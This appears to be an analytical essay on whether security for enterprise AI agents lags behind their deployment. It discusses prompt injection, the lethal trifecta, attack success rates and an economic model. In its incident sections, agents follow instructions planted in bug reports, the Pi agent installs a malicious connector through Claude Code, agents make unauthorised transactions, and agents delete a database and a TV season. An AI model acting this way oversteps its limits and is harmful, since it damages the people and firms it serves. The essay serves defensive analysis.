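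Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of organisations with autonomous agents. The share saying they let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were building towards this within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. It is hard to believe that practice changed this much in one month, and a different mix of respondents could easily produce the drop. Even in August, more than half said they allowed such changes or were building towards them.

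A project can also move more slowly than its sponsor wanted and still be too fast for the security team. In the Okta survey, only 27% agreed that their identity systems were fully equipped to govern agents and similar software at scale. Only 21% of Apono's respondents felt prepared for attacks on agents. If organisations deployed only what they could secure, more of those running agents would probably feel ready.

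### Controls that already work

A company that holds back its agents needs a way to eventually let them do more. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested whether existing security products could provide one for coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Gore set Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to allow every action by default, ran 23 tests on each, and repeated the tests after adding four kinds of control: a filter for malicious text, a scanner for "skills" (downloadable packages of instructions that teach an agent a task), a ban on the command for deleting files, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

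Claude Code's score rose from 14 to 20 out of 23 (60.9% to 87.0%), with each partial success counted as half. Codex's rose from 10.5 to 16 (45.7% to 69.6%). The sandbox and the skill scanner helped both agents, while the deletion ban helped only Claude Code. The text filter added nothing. It triggered in one of the nine tests meant for it, and it once wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack and broke it.

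Gore then built the three useful controls into a modified version of Pi, an open-source agent, which developers can install with a single command. The controls worked as well there as they had on Claude Code. Security teams could therefore give every developer the same controls without configuring each computer by hand. But tests involving the skill scanner took about two to eight minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds without it.

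One test of the unmodified Pi shows why a sandbox is worth having. Gore asked it to install a malicious connector, which Pi has no built-in means of doing. Pi searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the connector there instead of reporting that it had no built-in way to do so. A sandbox that confined Pi to its own folders would have prevented this, even though nobody had anticipated it.

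One researcher ran these basic checks to see whether each control worked at all, so they are weak evidence of how the controls would hold up against a determined attacker. With the controls in place, Claude Code lost points only in the tests of malicious content. The controls reduced what a misled agent could do, but the text filter did not make the agent harder to mislead.

OpenAI advises companies to start an agent with a narrow purpose and widen its access only as they gather evidence that its limits hold. Before each expansion, the security team should write down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. The agent may be fooled, but it has permission only to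 propose changes, and the repository's rules block unsafe ones.

OpenAI also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools, which complicates the case for caution. If the purchasing department finds the approved agent too restricted and starts using another without permission, deployment will look limited in the official figures even though the company's exposure has grown.

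### Why a careful firm might deploy less of a better agent

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, uses an economic model to work out how far a firm should hold back. The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (*α*) and how much to spend on defending it (*d*). It takes three other things as given: the AI's capability (*θ*), the firm's readiness to benefit from it (*μ*), and how severe the damage from a breach would be (*λ*). A firm that separates its data well and keeps permissions tight has a lower *λ*. Its profit is

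(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*

The first term is the value of the AI, and the second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which grows faster as deployment spreads. The third is the expected loss from breaches, which is the chance of a breach, *α*/(*α* + *d*), times the damage, *λαθ*. The last is the cost of defence.

Greater capability raises both the value of an agent and the damage it can do. Choi assumes that firms give a more capable model broader access in order to benefit from it, before their controls are mature enough to limit that access. The model need not be more dangerous in itself. For example, a company with a better purchasing agent might also let it negotiate prices and edit supplier records, so an attacker who fools it can do more damage.

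The firm first finds the best level of defence for any given deployment. If *λθ* is 1 or less, the potential damage is too small to justify spending anything. If it is greater than 1, the firm spends *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1), which reduces the chance of a breach to 1/√(*λθ*). Each unit of deployment then costs √(*λθ*) in expected damage and √(*λθ*) − 1 in defence, or 2√(*λθ*) − 1 in total. The firm expands until the rising cost of reorganisation cancels out the remaining benefit, which gives the best deployment as

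*α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*)

or *μ* + *θ*(1 − *λ*) if it spends nothing on defence.

When capability increases slightly, the value of each unit rises by the same amount. If the firm pays for defence, the security cost rises by √(*λ*/*θ*) times that amount, so it grows faster than the value when *θ* is below *λ*. Whether or not the firm pays for defence, a more capable AI leads it to deploy less when *λ* is above 1 and *θ* is below *λ*. Once *θ* passes *λ*, deployment rises again.

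In a numerical example, Choi sets *μ* to 2 and bases *λ* on IBM's estimates of the cost of data breaches, scaled so that the global average is 1. This gives healthcare a *λ* of 2 and retail 0.71. At a capability of 0.5, each unit of AI is worth 2.5 to a healthcare firm and brings an expected loss of 1, so the firm deploys 1.5 units. At a capability of 2, each unit is worth 4, an increase of 1.5, but the security cost rises by 2 to 3 (1 spent on defence and 2 in expected losses), so the firm deploys only 1 unit.

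| Capability (*θ*) | Value per unit, both firms | Security cost per unit, healthcare | Deployment, healthcare | Deployment, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.66 | 1.34 | 3.63 |

Capability would have to reach 4.5, nine times its starting level, before the healthcare firm deployed as much as it did at the beginning. If the firm could instead reduce *λ* from 2 to 1 by tightening permissions and separating its data, it would deploy 2.17 units at a capability of 2, more than twice as much as before. The units are arbitrary and the figures are not estimates for real hospitals, but they show how better security could increase deployment.

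In this model, both views can be right about the same firm, because it limits deployment when its controls fall behind what its AI can do. Some evidence suggests that stronger controls and wider use go together. The 92 companies that Tinkoff and colleagues found to be gaining most from AI were 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling agents other than coding agents. They were also more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. But the group is small, and companies with more agents have more such actions to prevent.

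### When the firm misjudges its own risk

The model assumes the firm knows *λ*. Suppose the healthcare firm wrongly believes its *λ* is 0.71, like the retailer's. At a capability of 2, it deploys 2.62 units instead of 1 and spends only about 0.5 on defence. It expects a profit of 3.42, but on average it loses 2.24. With the correct estimate, it would have made 0.50.

Firms can also overestimate the danger and deploy too little. The two errors don't cancel out, because firms that underestimate the danger deploy more and so run a disproportionate share of the agents in use. A firm that can't list its agents or trace what they do, as many admit in surveys, has little basis for estimating *λ*.

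Even a firm that judges its own losses perfectly may ignore other people's. If a purchasing agent leaks one supplier's prices to another, the supplier bears much of the harm. In Choi's example of a financial firm, with a *λ* of 1.25 and a capability of 2, the firm deploys 1.84 units. If outsiders' losses from a breach equal the firm's, a regulator who could limit deployment but not improve the firm's defences would allow only 0.26 units.

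Choi also leaves out attackers who adapt to what firms deploy, and competition, which could push a firm to adopt a more capable system before it is ready. The central prediction is that, as models improve, firms with weak access controls and a lot to lose will expand their use of AI more slowly than others, or even reduce it. This could be tested with data on how much access organisations give their agents as the agents become more capable, but no existing dataset records that.

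## The view that agents cannot be fully secured by catching up

Both views so far treat security as work an organisation could finish, whether the security team is late with it or the organisation holds back its agents until it is done. A third group objects to the word "lag" because it suggests that a remedy exists but is late. Prompt injection has no complete remedy, so hidden instructions in a supplier's email could fool even a purchasing agent whose security work is up to date.

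OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But models have become much harder to fool since then, and the article's title suggests that the browser-based form may now be solved.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the form entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command.

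An agent's scaffolding, the software around its language model, joins the company's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email into a single sequence of tokens. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model processes. The scaffolding can mark where the email begins, but the model has only learned to take those markers into account, and nothing forces it to do so. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from.

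Developers can't just train a model to ignore every instruction in an email, because some are legitimate. If a supplier writes "please quote order 4471 with your payment", the purchasing agent should do so. "Please use our new bank account" looks like the same kind of request but could be fraudulent, and the agent can't tell from the email whether the supplier has really changed banks.

Developers can make the model harder to fool. OpenAI, for example, trains its models against an automated attacker, and other companies sell filters that look for suspicious text. Willison is deeply suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack that the filter misses.

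### The lethal trifecta

An agent has Willison's "lethal trifecta" if it can read private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Together, these capabilities let an attacker steal data through the agent. Bowley's *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* gives invoices as an example of private data and supplier documents as an example of untrusted text. The purchasing agent handles similar material. It reads confidential contracts, opens emails from anyone who knows its address, and can reply to them, so a single email could get it to send one supplier's prices to another.

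The third capability is harder to remove than it looks. Willison points out that an agent can pass information to an outsider by loading an image from a web address or by giving the user a link to click. A company that blocks its purchasing agent from sending email may therefore not have stopped it from leaking information.

The trifecta also tests only for data theft. The purchasing agent can pay a false invoice without revealing anything, as long as it reads untrusted text and has the power to pay. Other harms require even less. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The user misses the deadline, although no information has left the company.

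### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to fool 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded overall, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

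These rates could be too high for a real company, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas real attackers often have to guess. They could also be too low, because attempts that participants never submitted for judging counted as failures. The paper's co-authors include staff from several of the developers whose models were tested, although participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

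Developers have published much better figures for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a resistance rate of 99.79% against attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. In October, OpenAI reported 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The two models' rates differ by less than three percentage points, but Sol's means about 14 times as many successful attacks.

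Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, also tests models for developers, giving the attacker up to 15 attempts in each scenario.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own, per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
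| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |

The Decoder reported the two Claude figures. They may not be comparable with OpenAI's because Gray Swan updates its collection of attacks, but both developers cut their rates by more than half from one model to the next.

The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser. This is the best evidence against the third view. Still, even a perfect score on 129 randomly sampled situations would be compatible with up to about 2.3% of the situations a browser agent meets being vulnerable (at 95% confidence). These scenarios weren't a random sample, and attackers will look for situations the testers didn't think of. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a set of tests built around office tasks, produced successful attacks on leading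 models from every provider tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding successful attacks.

An agent can also do the wrong thing without an attacker. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, all of which could be completed safely. Even with a policy telling it when to ask for approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

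### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

A low success rate protects a company less if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

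| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |

When each attempt has a small chance of success, making a model ten times as resistant means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. This helps if each attempt is expensive or likely to get the attacker caught, but it helps much less if the attacker only has to send another email.

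But real attempts are not independent, so the formula can exaggerate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for strong attacks on that model. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

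The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt works 2% of the time at half of all companies and never at the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each company, the attacker has succeeded at only 43% of them, rather than the 63% expected if all were equally vulnerable. This is little comfort to a company in the vulnerable half, where the figure is 87%, and it probably doesn't know which half it is in.

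The environment an agent works in can matter more than the number of attack attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A company choosing how to connect its purchasing agent to the payment system would be better off checking the figures for that kind of connection than the model's overall score.

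The company also might not see most of the attempts. If its agent uses a model anyone can buy, an attacker can practise on a private copy of the setup and send only what works. The same attack doesn't always work twice, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

### Taking the absence of disaster as proof of safety

Given how often attacks can succeed in tests, it is reasonable to ask why companies keep giving agents more freedom. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published in December, Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm. He was recommending an essay of the same name by security researcher Johann Rehberger.

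Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, starts from the claim that language models are unreliable and that the systems around them should treat them as untrusted. Companies nevertheless let model output trigger actions with serious consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Eventually they take the lack of a successful attack as a sign of good security. According to a summary on daily.dev, Rehberger also blames competition, since the large AI vendors acknowledge these weaknesses but ship anyway.

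The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain how NASA came to accept a known fault in the space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings. When engineers found erosion on a ring after an early flight, they investigated, decided the safety margin was large enough, and kept flying. The erosion recurred on later flights, and they came to expect it. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching Challenger the next day, but the company's managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. Challenger launched in unusually cold weather, a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

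Willison describes the normalisation of deviance as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols. Vaughan's account is more unsettling, because the people involved mostly followed the rules. As Orange Pill Wiki's *Normalization of Deviance* summarises it, the standard slipped through small accommodations that each seemed reasonable, and no one would have recognised any single decision as wrong.

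This could happen with the purchasing agent. At first a clerk approves every payment. After three months without an error, the clerk approves only payments above €1,000, and after a year only those above €10,000. A committee signs off on each change and has data to support it. Something like this may already be common, since most respondents in the survey Zorz reported had dropped human approval for some AI decisions.

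The comparison is strongest on what a run of successes can prove. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if all the flights had been alike, 24 successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 12% per flight (again at 95% confidence), and none of them had launched in such cold. The purchasing agent's record could be much longer and still have the same flaw. Ten thousand correctly paid invoices are good evidence that the agent rarely misreads an invoice, but if no attacker wrote any of them, they are not evidence of how it handles an attack.

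Companies are in some respects worse off than NASA was. Engineers could examine the boosters after a flight and see the damage, while an agent fooled by an attacker may give an answer that looks normal. Attackers, unlike cold weather, also adapt to their target.

The comparison with the shuttle is unfair to companies in other respects. A shuttle launch risked seven lives at once, but a company can start its agent on small payments, lose a little money and learn from it. Models also improve between versions, so a better model may justify removing a check. Willison notes, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, that Anthropic is so confident in "auto mode", which lets its coding agent work without a person approving each action, that it has made it the default on several plans. Whether this is justified confidence or normalised deviance depends on whether the evidence comes from tests against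 determined attackers or only from months without a complaint.

Rehberger's argument therefore explains how companies could become overconfident, but it can't show how large the danger is. He would expect a quiet year before a disaster, but a quiet year would also be expected if the danger were small.

### Living with an attack that nobody can fully stop

One reply is that companies already live with unsolved attacks. No amount of training stops every employee from believing a fraudulent email, but companies still give their staff email accounts. They require a second person to approve large payments, limit what each account can reach, and accept some losses. On this view, the lack of a complete remedy is as poor a reason to ban agents as it is to ban email.

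I think this reply is right but incomplete, because an agent differs from an employee in important ways. Thousands of companies may run the same model, so an attack that works at one may work at many. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. An employee may also become suspicious after a third strange email in a week, while an agent may treat each one as new. But a company can restrict an agent far more tightly than it could a person.

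The other reply is to remove one of the trifecta's three conditions. Phoenix, in *The Lethal Trifecta*, calls any two of them "survivable". Removing any one makes the purchasing agent less useful. Without access to contracts, it can't check an invoice. If it reads only a form with fixed fields, suppliers can no longer send ordinary emails. If it can't send anything, a clerk has to handle every reply and payment, which takes back much of the time the agent saved.

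Partial restrictions, such as requiring a person to approve payments to new accounts, often have smaller drawbacks. Suppose attackers send the agent 1,000 hostile emails in a year and 0.21% work. About two will succeed, and if the agent can pay up to €500,000 to any account, they could cost the company €1 million. A model ten times as resistant would still leave an expected loss of up to about €100,000. With the approval rule, an attacker who wants money sent to a new account must also fool the person approving the payment.

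Dziemian and colleagues recommend going further and designing systems so that untrusted text can't decide what the agent does next. In a purchasing system, one model with no permissions could read the email and fill in a form with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. Conventional software would then check those against the contract and pay the account on file. A malicious email could still get the model to enter a false amount, but the software would reject anything above the contract price. The drawback is that a person would again have to handle unusual invoices, which were much of the reason for using an agent.

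Listing agents and limiting their permissions won't make a model immune to a malicious email, but a company can't remove a dangerous combination of tools it doesn't know about. Willison says that vendors promptly fixed almost all the data-theft flaws he had collected, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Vendors can't do that when an employee combines a mailbox tool from one company with a web tool from another. Each tool may be safe alone, but together they can complete the trifecta without the security team knowing.

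## What recorded incidents say about the three views

Each of the three views implies a different pattern of incidents. If security has fallen behind, most incidents should involve a known control that nobody applied. If organisations hold back the agents they can't secure, narrow permissions should keep the harm small. If catching up isn't enough, some attacks should succeed even with every available control in place. Five incidents between August 2025 and October 2026 allow a rough test. In one, an attacker could mislead the agent. In two, attackers stole the keys that a tool used to reach company data. In the other two, an agent did the damage without an attacker.

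### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. In December 2025 its developers added an AI agent to sort the reports that users file on GitHub, the website where the team keeps its code. According to *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, the security researcher who found the flaw, anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by filing a report. The agent could edit files, search the web and run any command on its machine. An attacker could therefore put an instruction in a report's title and have the agent carry it out.

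The agent's GitHub permissions were restricted, and it couldn't publish software directly. But it shared temporary storage with the process that released Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who tampered with that storage could steal the release keys, which also worked for the versions that ordinary users install. A review of the agent's permissions would have missed much of the access an attacker could gain through it.

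The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the model that best resisted attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. In the researcher's tests on a copy of Cline's project, the agent followed the planted instruction every time. The instruction was to install a helper tool, which probably resembles a coding agent's normal work.

The researcher reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email on 1 January 2026. The researcher tried again on 8 January, 18 January (in a message to the chief executive) and 7 February. The only reply was a ticket number. On 9 February, 39 days after the first report, the researcher published the flaw, and Cline removed the agent the same day.

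Cline also tried to replace its release keys, but it deleted the wrong one. The researcher then passed on an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working keys, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), someone used a compromised key on 17 February to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. This version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the user's computer.

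Cline withdrew the version after eight hours. By then it had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to the grith.ai blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The number of machines may be lower than the title suggests, since one machine can download a package several times. The post also states as fact that the thief got the key by misleading the agent, but the researcher calls this the most obvious route, not a proven one.

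The case supports part of the third view, because a planted instruction could steer an agent running on one of the most resistant models of its time. But known controls would have prevented the harm. The researcher recommended letting the agent only read files and use a few GitHub commands. This would barely have limited its work, since sorting bug reports doesn't require running arbitrary programs. Even after the theft, revoking the right key would have prevented the unauthorised release. Cline admitted that its response time was "unacceptable" and that it should have looked into the second warning more carefully.

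### Stolen keys at Salesloft and Context.ai

In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift, a sales chat tool that companies connect to their customer records in Salesforce. With the tokens, they could copy those records without having to trick an AI model. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* lists Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler among the firms affected. The report calls Drift a plugin, not an agent, but agents often connect to company data with the same kind of token.

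The theft began at a supplier, but Verizon's findings suggest that the customers still had some defence. Verizon traces many of 2025's cloud incidents involving suppliers to weak login protection, keys that nobody had changed, or excessive permissions. A customer that let Drift read only a few fields would presumably have lost less.

Least privilege is hard to apply. Verizon describes informed decisions about it in complex cloud systems as "almost impossible" under normal time pressure. In one set of data from suppliers' cloud systems, about half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions were still open after almost eight months. This is a measured lag, but it concerns cloud accounts in general, not AI agents specifically.

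The second theft started with malware at Context.ai, which makes an AI office suite. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the infection to about February 2026. The attackers used Context.ai's Google Workspace tokens to get into the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. There they reached configuration settings for a reportedly limited subset of customer projects. Such settings can include passwords and keys. According to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, Vercel found no evidence that the attackers had read the settings marked as sensitive or tampered with the software packages it publishes.

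Of the five cases, this one fits the second view best, because the attackers got in but don't seem to have reached the most valuable data. But the safeguards protected the data rather than the AI tool, whose tokens could let an attacker into Vercel's systems. The protection also covered only secrets that someone had marked as sensitive.

### Two deletions without an attacker

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as the startup PocketOS and reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found a key in the code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted both the database and the backups. If so, the agent was able to delete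 them because a key had been left in the code, not because anyone had decided it should have that power.

Nine seconds is too short for monitoring to help. Even the fastest organisations in EMA's survey needed minutes to contain an agent. For this kind of accident, only limits set in advance would work, such as keeping keys out of the code, requiring a person's approval before a deletion, or storing backups where the agent can't reach them.

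An AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition show's upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server and erased months of work weeks before the release, so the show can't air. The details are less certain than in Cline's case. Companies kept backups long before they had AI agents, and if the reports are right, a backup that the agent couldn't reach would have saved the season.

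| Incident | Access that mattered | Control that would probably have helped | Warning beforehand | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, February 2026 | Running any command, next to the release process | Fewer tools for the agent; revoking the right key | Yes, from 1 January | About 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised version |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customer records in Salesforce | Narrower token permissions | Unclear | Data stolen from many companies |
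| Vercel, disclosed April 2026 | Google Workspace tokens | Narrower token permissions | Unclear | Some customers' settings exposed |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A key found in the code | Approval for deletions; separate backups | Unclear | Database and backups deleted |
| Swedish TV show, October 2026 | The production server | A separate backup | Unclear | Finished season reportedly lost |

### What the large breach studies count

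Individual cases can't show how common such incidents are. Two large annual studies come closer, but neither gives a usable figure for agents.

The Ponemon Institute carries out a study of the cost of data breaches, which IBM sponsors and analyses. The latest edition (IBM, 2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach targeting their AI models or applications. A year earlier, the share was 13%, and another 8% did not know (IBM, 2025). These shares cover only organisations that had suffered a breach, and "AI models or applications" includes chatbots as well as agents. IBM's more widely quoted finding, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", is about attackers who used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware.

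The most common causes of the AI breaches were compromised plug-ins, applications or connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). Both are familiar problems with known remedies. Prompt injection was among the most expensive kinds of attack, costing $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. But only about 120 organisations had an AI breach of any kind, so the prompt injection average must come from few cases, and one very costly breach could have raised it a lot.

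IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. How strongly this links breaches to missing controls depends on how many of the other organisations lacked them too. IBM also reports that 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. If the two figures refer to the same controls, and exactly 20% of the 602 organisations had an AI breach, then about 52% of those without a breach lacked the controls.

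| | Organisations | With an AI breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| Lacked them | 361 | 111 | 31% |

On these assumptions, organisations without controls were more than seven times as likely to have had an AI breach. This is some of the best evidence for the first view's claim that known controls matter, but the true difference could be much smaller, because an organisation that has had a breach is more likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper". But organisations that barely use AI would have neither controls nor AI breaches, which would hide part of the difference. IBM also sells security products, including tools for protecting data.

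Verizon's study is much larger. The latest edition, *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), covers more than 31,000 incidents that took place between November 2024 and October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. The deletion at PocketOS was therefore an incident but not a breach, so it would not appear in a count of breaches.

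Verizon's headline findings about AI concern attackers' use of it and employees' use of unapproved services. The share of employees who regularly use AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45% as use of unapproved AI, but the figure in the report includes all regular users, "authorized or not". A regular user is anyone who opened an AI service at least once every 15 days, so many of them probably just asked a chatbot a question.

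A less prominent finding is more relevant to unapproved agents. At the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers, and these often collect what the user is viewing, including internal pages. In data from leak-detection tools, Verizon found that using unapproved AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in 2025. Its share had quadrupled in a year.

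Verizon also sorts incidents by who caused them: outsiders, insiders or business partners. An agent that deletes a database doesn't fit easily into any of these groups, and an analyst would probably record it as an error by the employee running it. Agents could therefore be involved in more incidents than a search of the records would find. Both studies are also already old for this subject, because they stopped collecting data before the incidents at Vercel, PocketOS and the Swedish show came to light.

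### The missing denominator

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security, so it has an interest in making the risk look large. But even if every case is genuine, it is hard to tell how common such damage is without knowing how many agents were running. The 188 cases would amount to about one per 530 agents if 100,000 were running, and one per 530,000 if 100 million were.

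The number of recorded incidents is roughly

*N* × *r* × *q*

where *N* is the number of agents in use, *r* is the rate at which they cause incidents and *q* is the share of incidents that somebody notices and reports. Suppose there are 10,000 agents in the first year, 2% of them cause an incident and one incident in ten is reported, which makes 20 on record. In the second year there are 30,000 agents, only 1% cause an incident, and one in five is reported, which makes 60. The record has tripled although the typical agent has become half as dangerous. The real number of incidents has risen too, but only from 200 to 300.

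The same problem affects the rise in IBM's figure from 13% to 20%. If use of AI applications in IBM's sample tripled, as regular use among employees did in Verizon's data, breaches relative to use fell by about half. Nobody knows whether it did, and the two studies cover different organisations. IBM's figure could therefore have risen whether AI applications became safer or more dangerous.

*q* is at least as hard to estimate as *N*. Verizon acknowledges that many breaches go unreported and that victims don't know about many more. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk expert, adds in an appendix to Verizon's report that the data exclude attacks that failed or that a control blocked. An agent that quietly sends a supplier's prices to a competitor may never appear in anyone's statistics, unlike one that deletes a television season, which will make the news.

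Researchers' demonstrations can't replace records of real attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. This shows that the weaknesses exist, but the number of demonstrations depends on how many researchers are looking, and none of these was a criminal attack on a company. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing prompt injection tools aimed at agents. The difference between demonstrations and criminal attacks may therefore matter less in future, although developing a tool doesn't mean that criminals can use it successfully.

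### What each side can fairly conclude

In all five cases, a known control would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. This supports the view that security has fallen behind, but less strongly than it seems to, because incidents happen disproportionately where controls are missing, even if such places are rare. If 95% of agents were well secured and the other 5% were each 50 times as likely to cause an incident, that 5% would still cause about 72% of incidents. People can also nearly always name a missing control afterwards. The cases show that lagging security has caused harm, but not how large the lag is or whether it is growing.

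Incident records are a poor test of the view that organisations mostly hold agents back, because successful restraint leaves no record. A company that lets its purchasing agent draft payments but not send them has nothing to report when the agent makes a mistake and a clerk catches it. The shortage of such cases is therefore not evidence against this view. But not every organisation is cautious. Cline let an agent that took text from strangers run any command, and the Swedish producers reportedly gave one access to the server that held a finished season. Five cases can't show whether these organisations were typical.

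None of the five incidents required an attack that could beat every available control, but this is only weak evidence against the third view. Attackers have little reason to spend effort on a well-defended company while others leave release keys within an agent's reach, so harder attacks may become common only once the easy ones stop working. Some successful prompt injections may also have gone unnoticed.

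## Why people who see a risk may keep quiet

Of the five incidents, only Cline's is known to have followed a warning, and that came from an outsider. Managers can overrule a warning, as they did before the Challenger launch, but it can also happen that nobody gives one. People have several reasons to keep quiet about a risk, and most get stronger when the product is popular.

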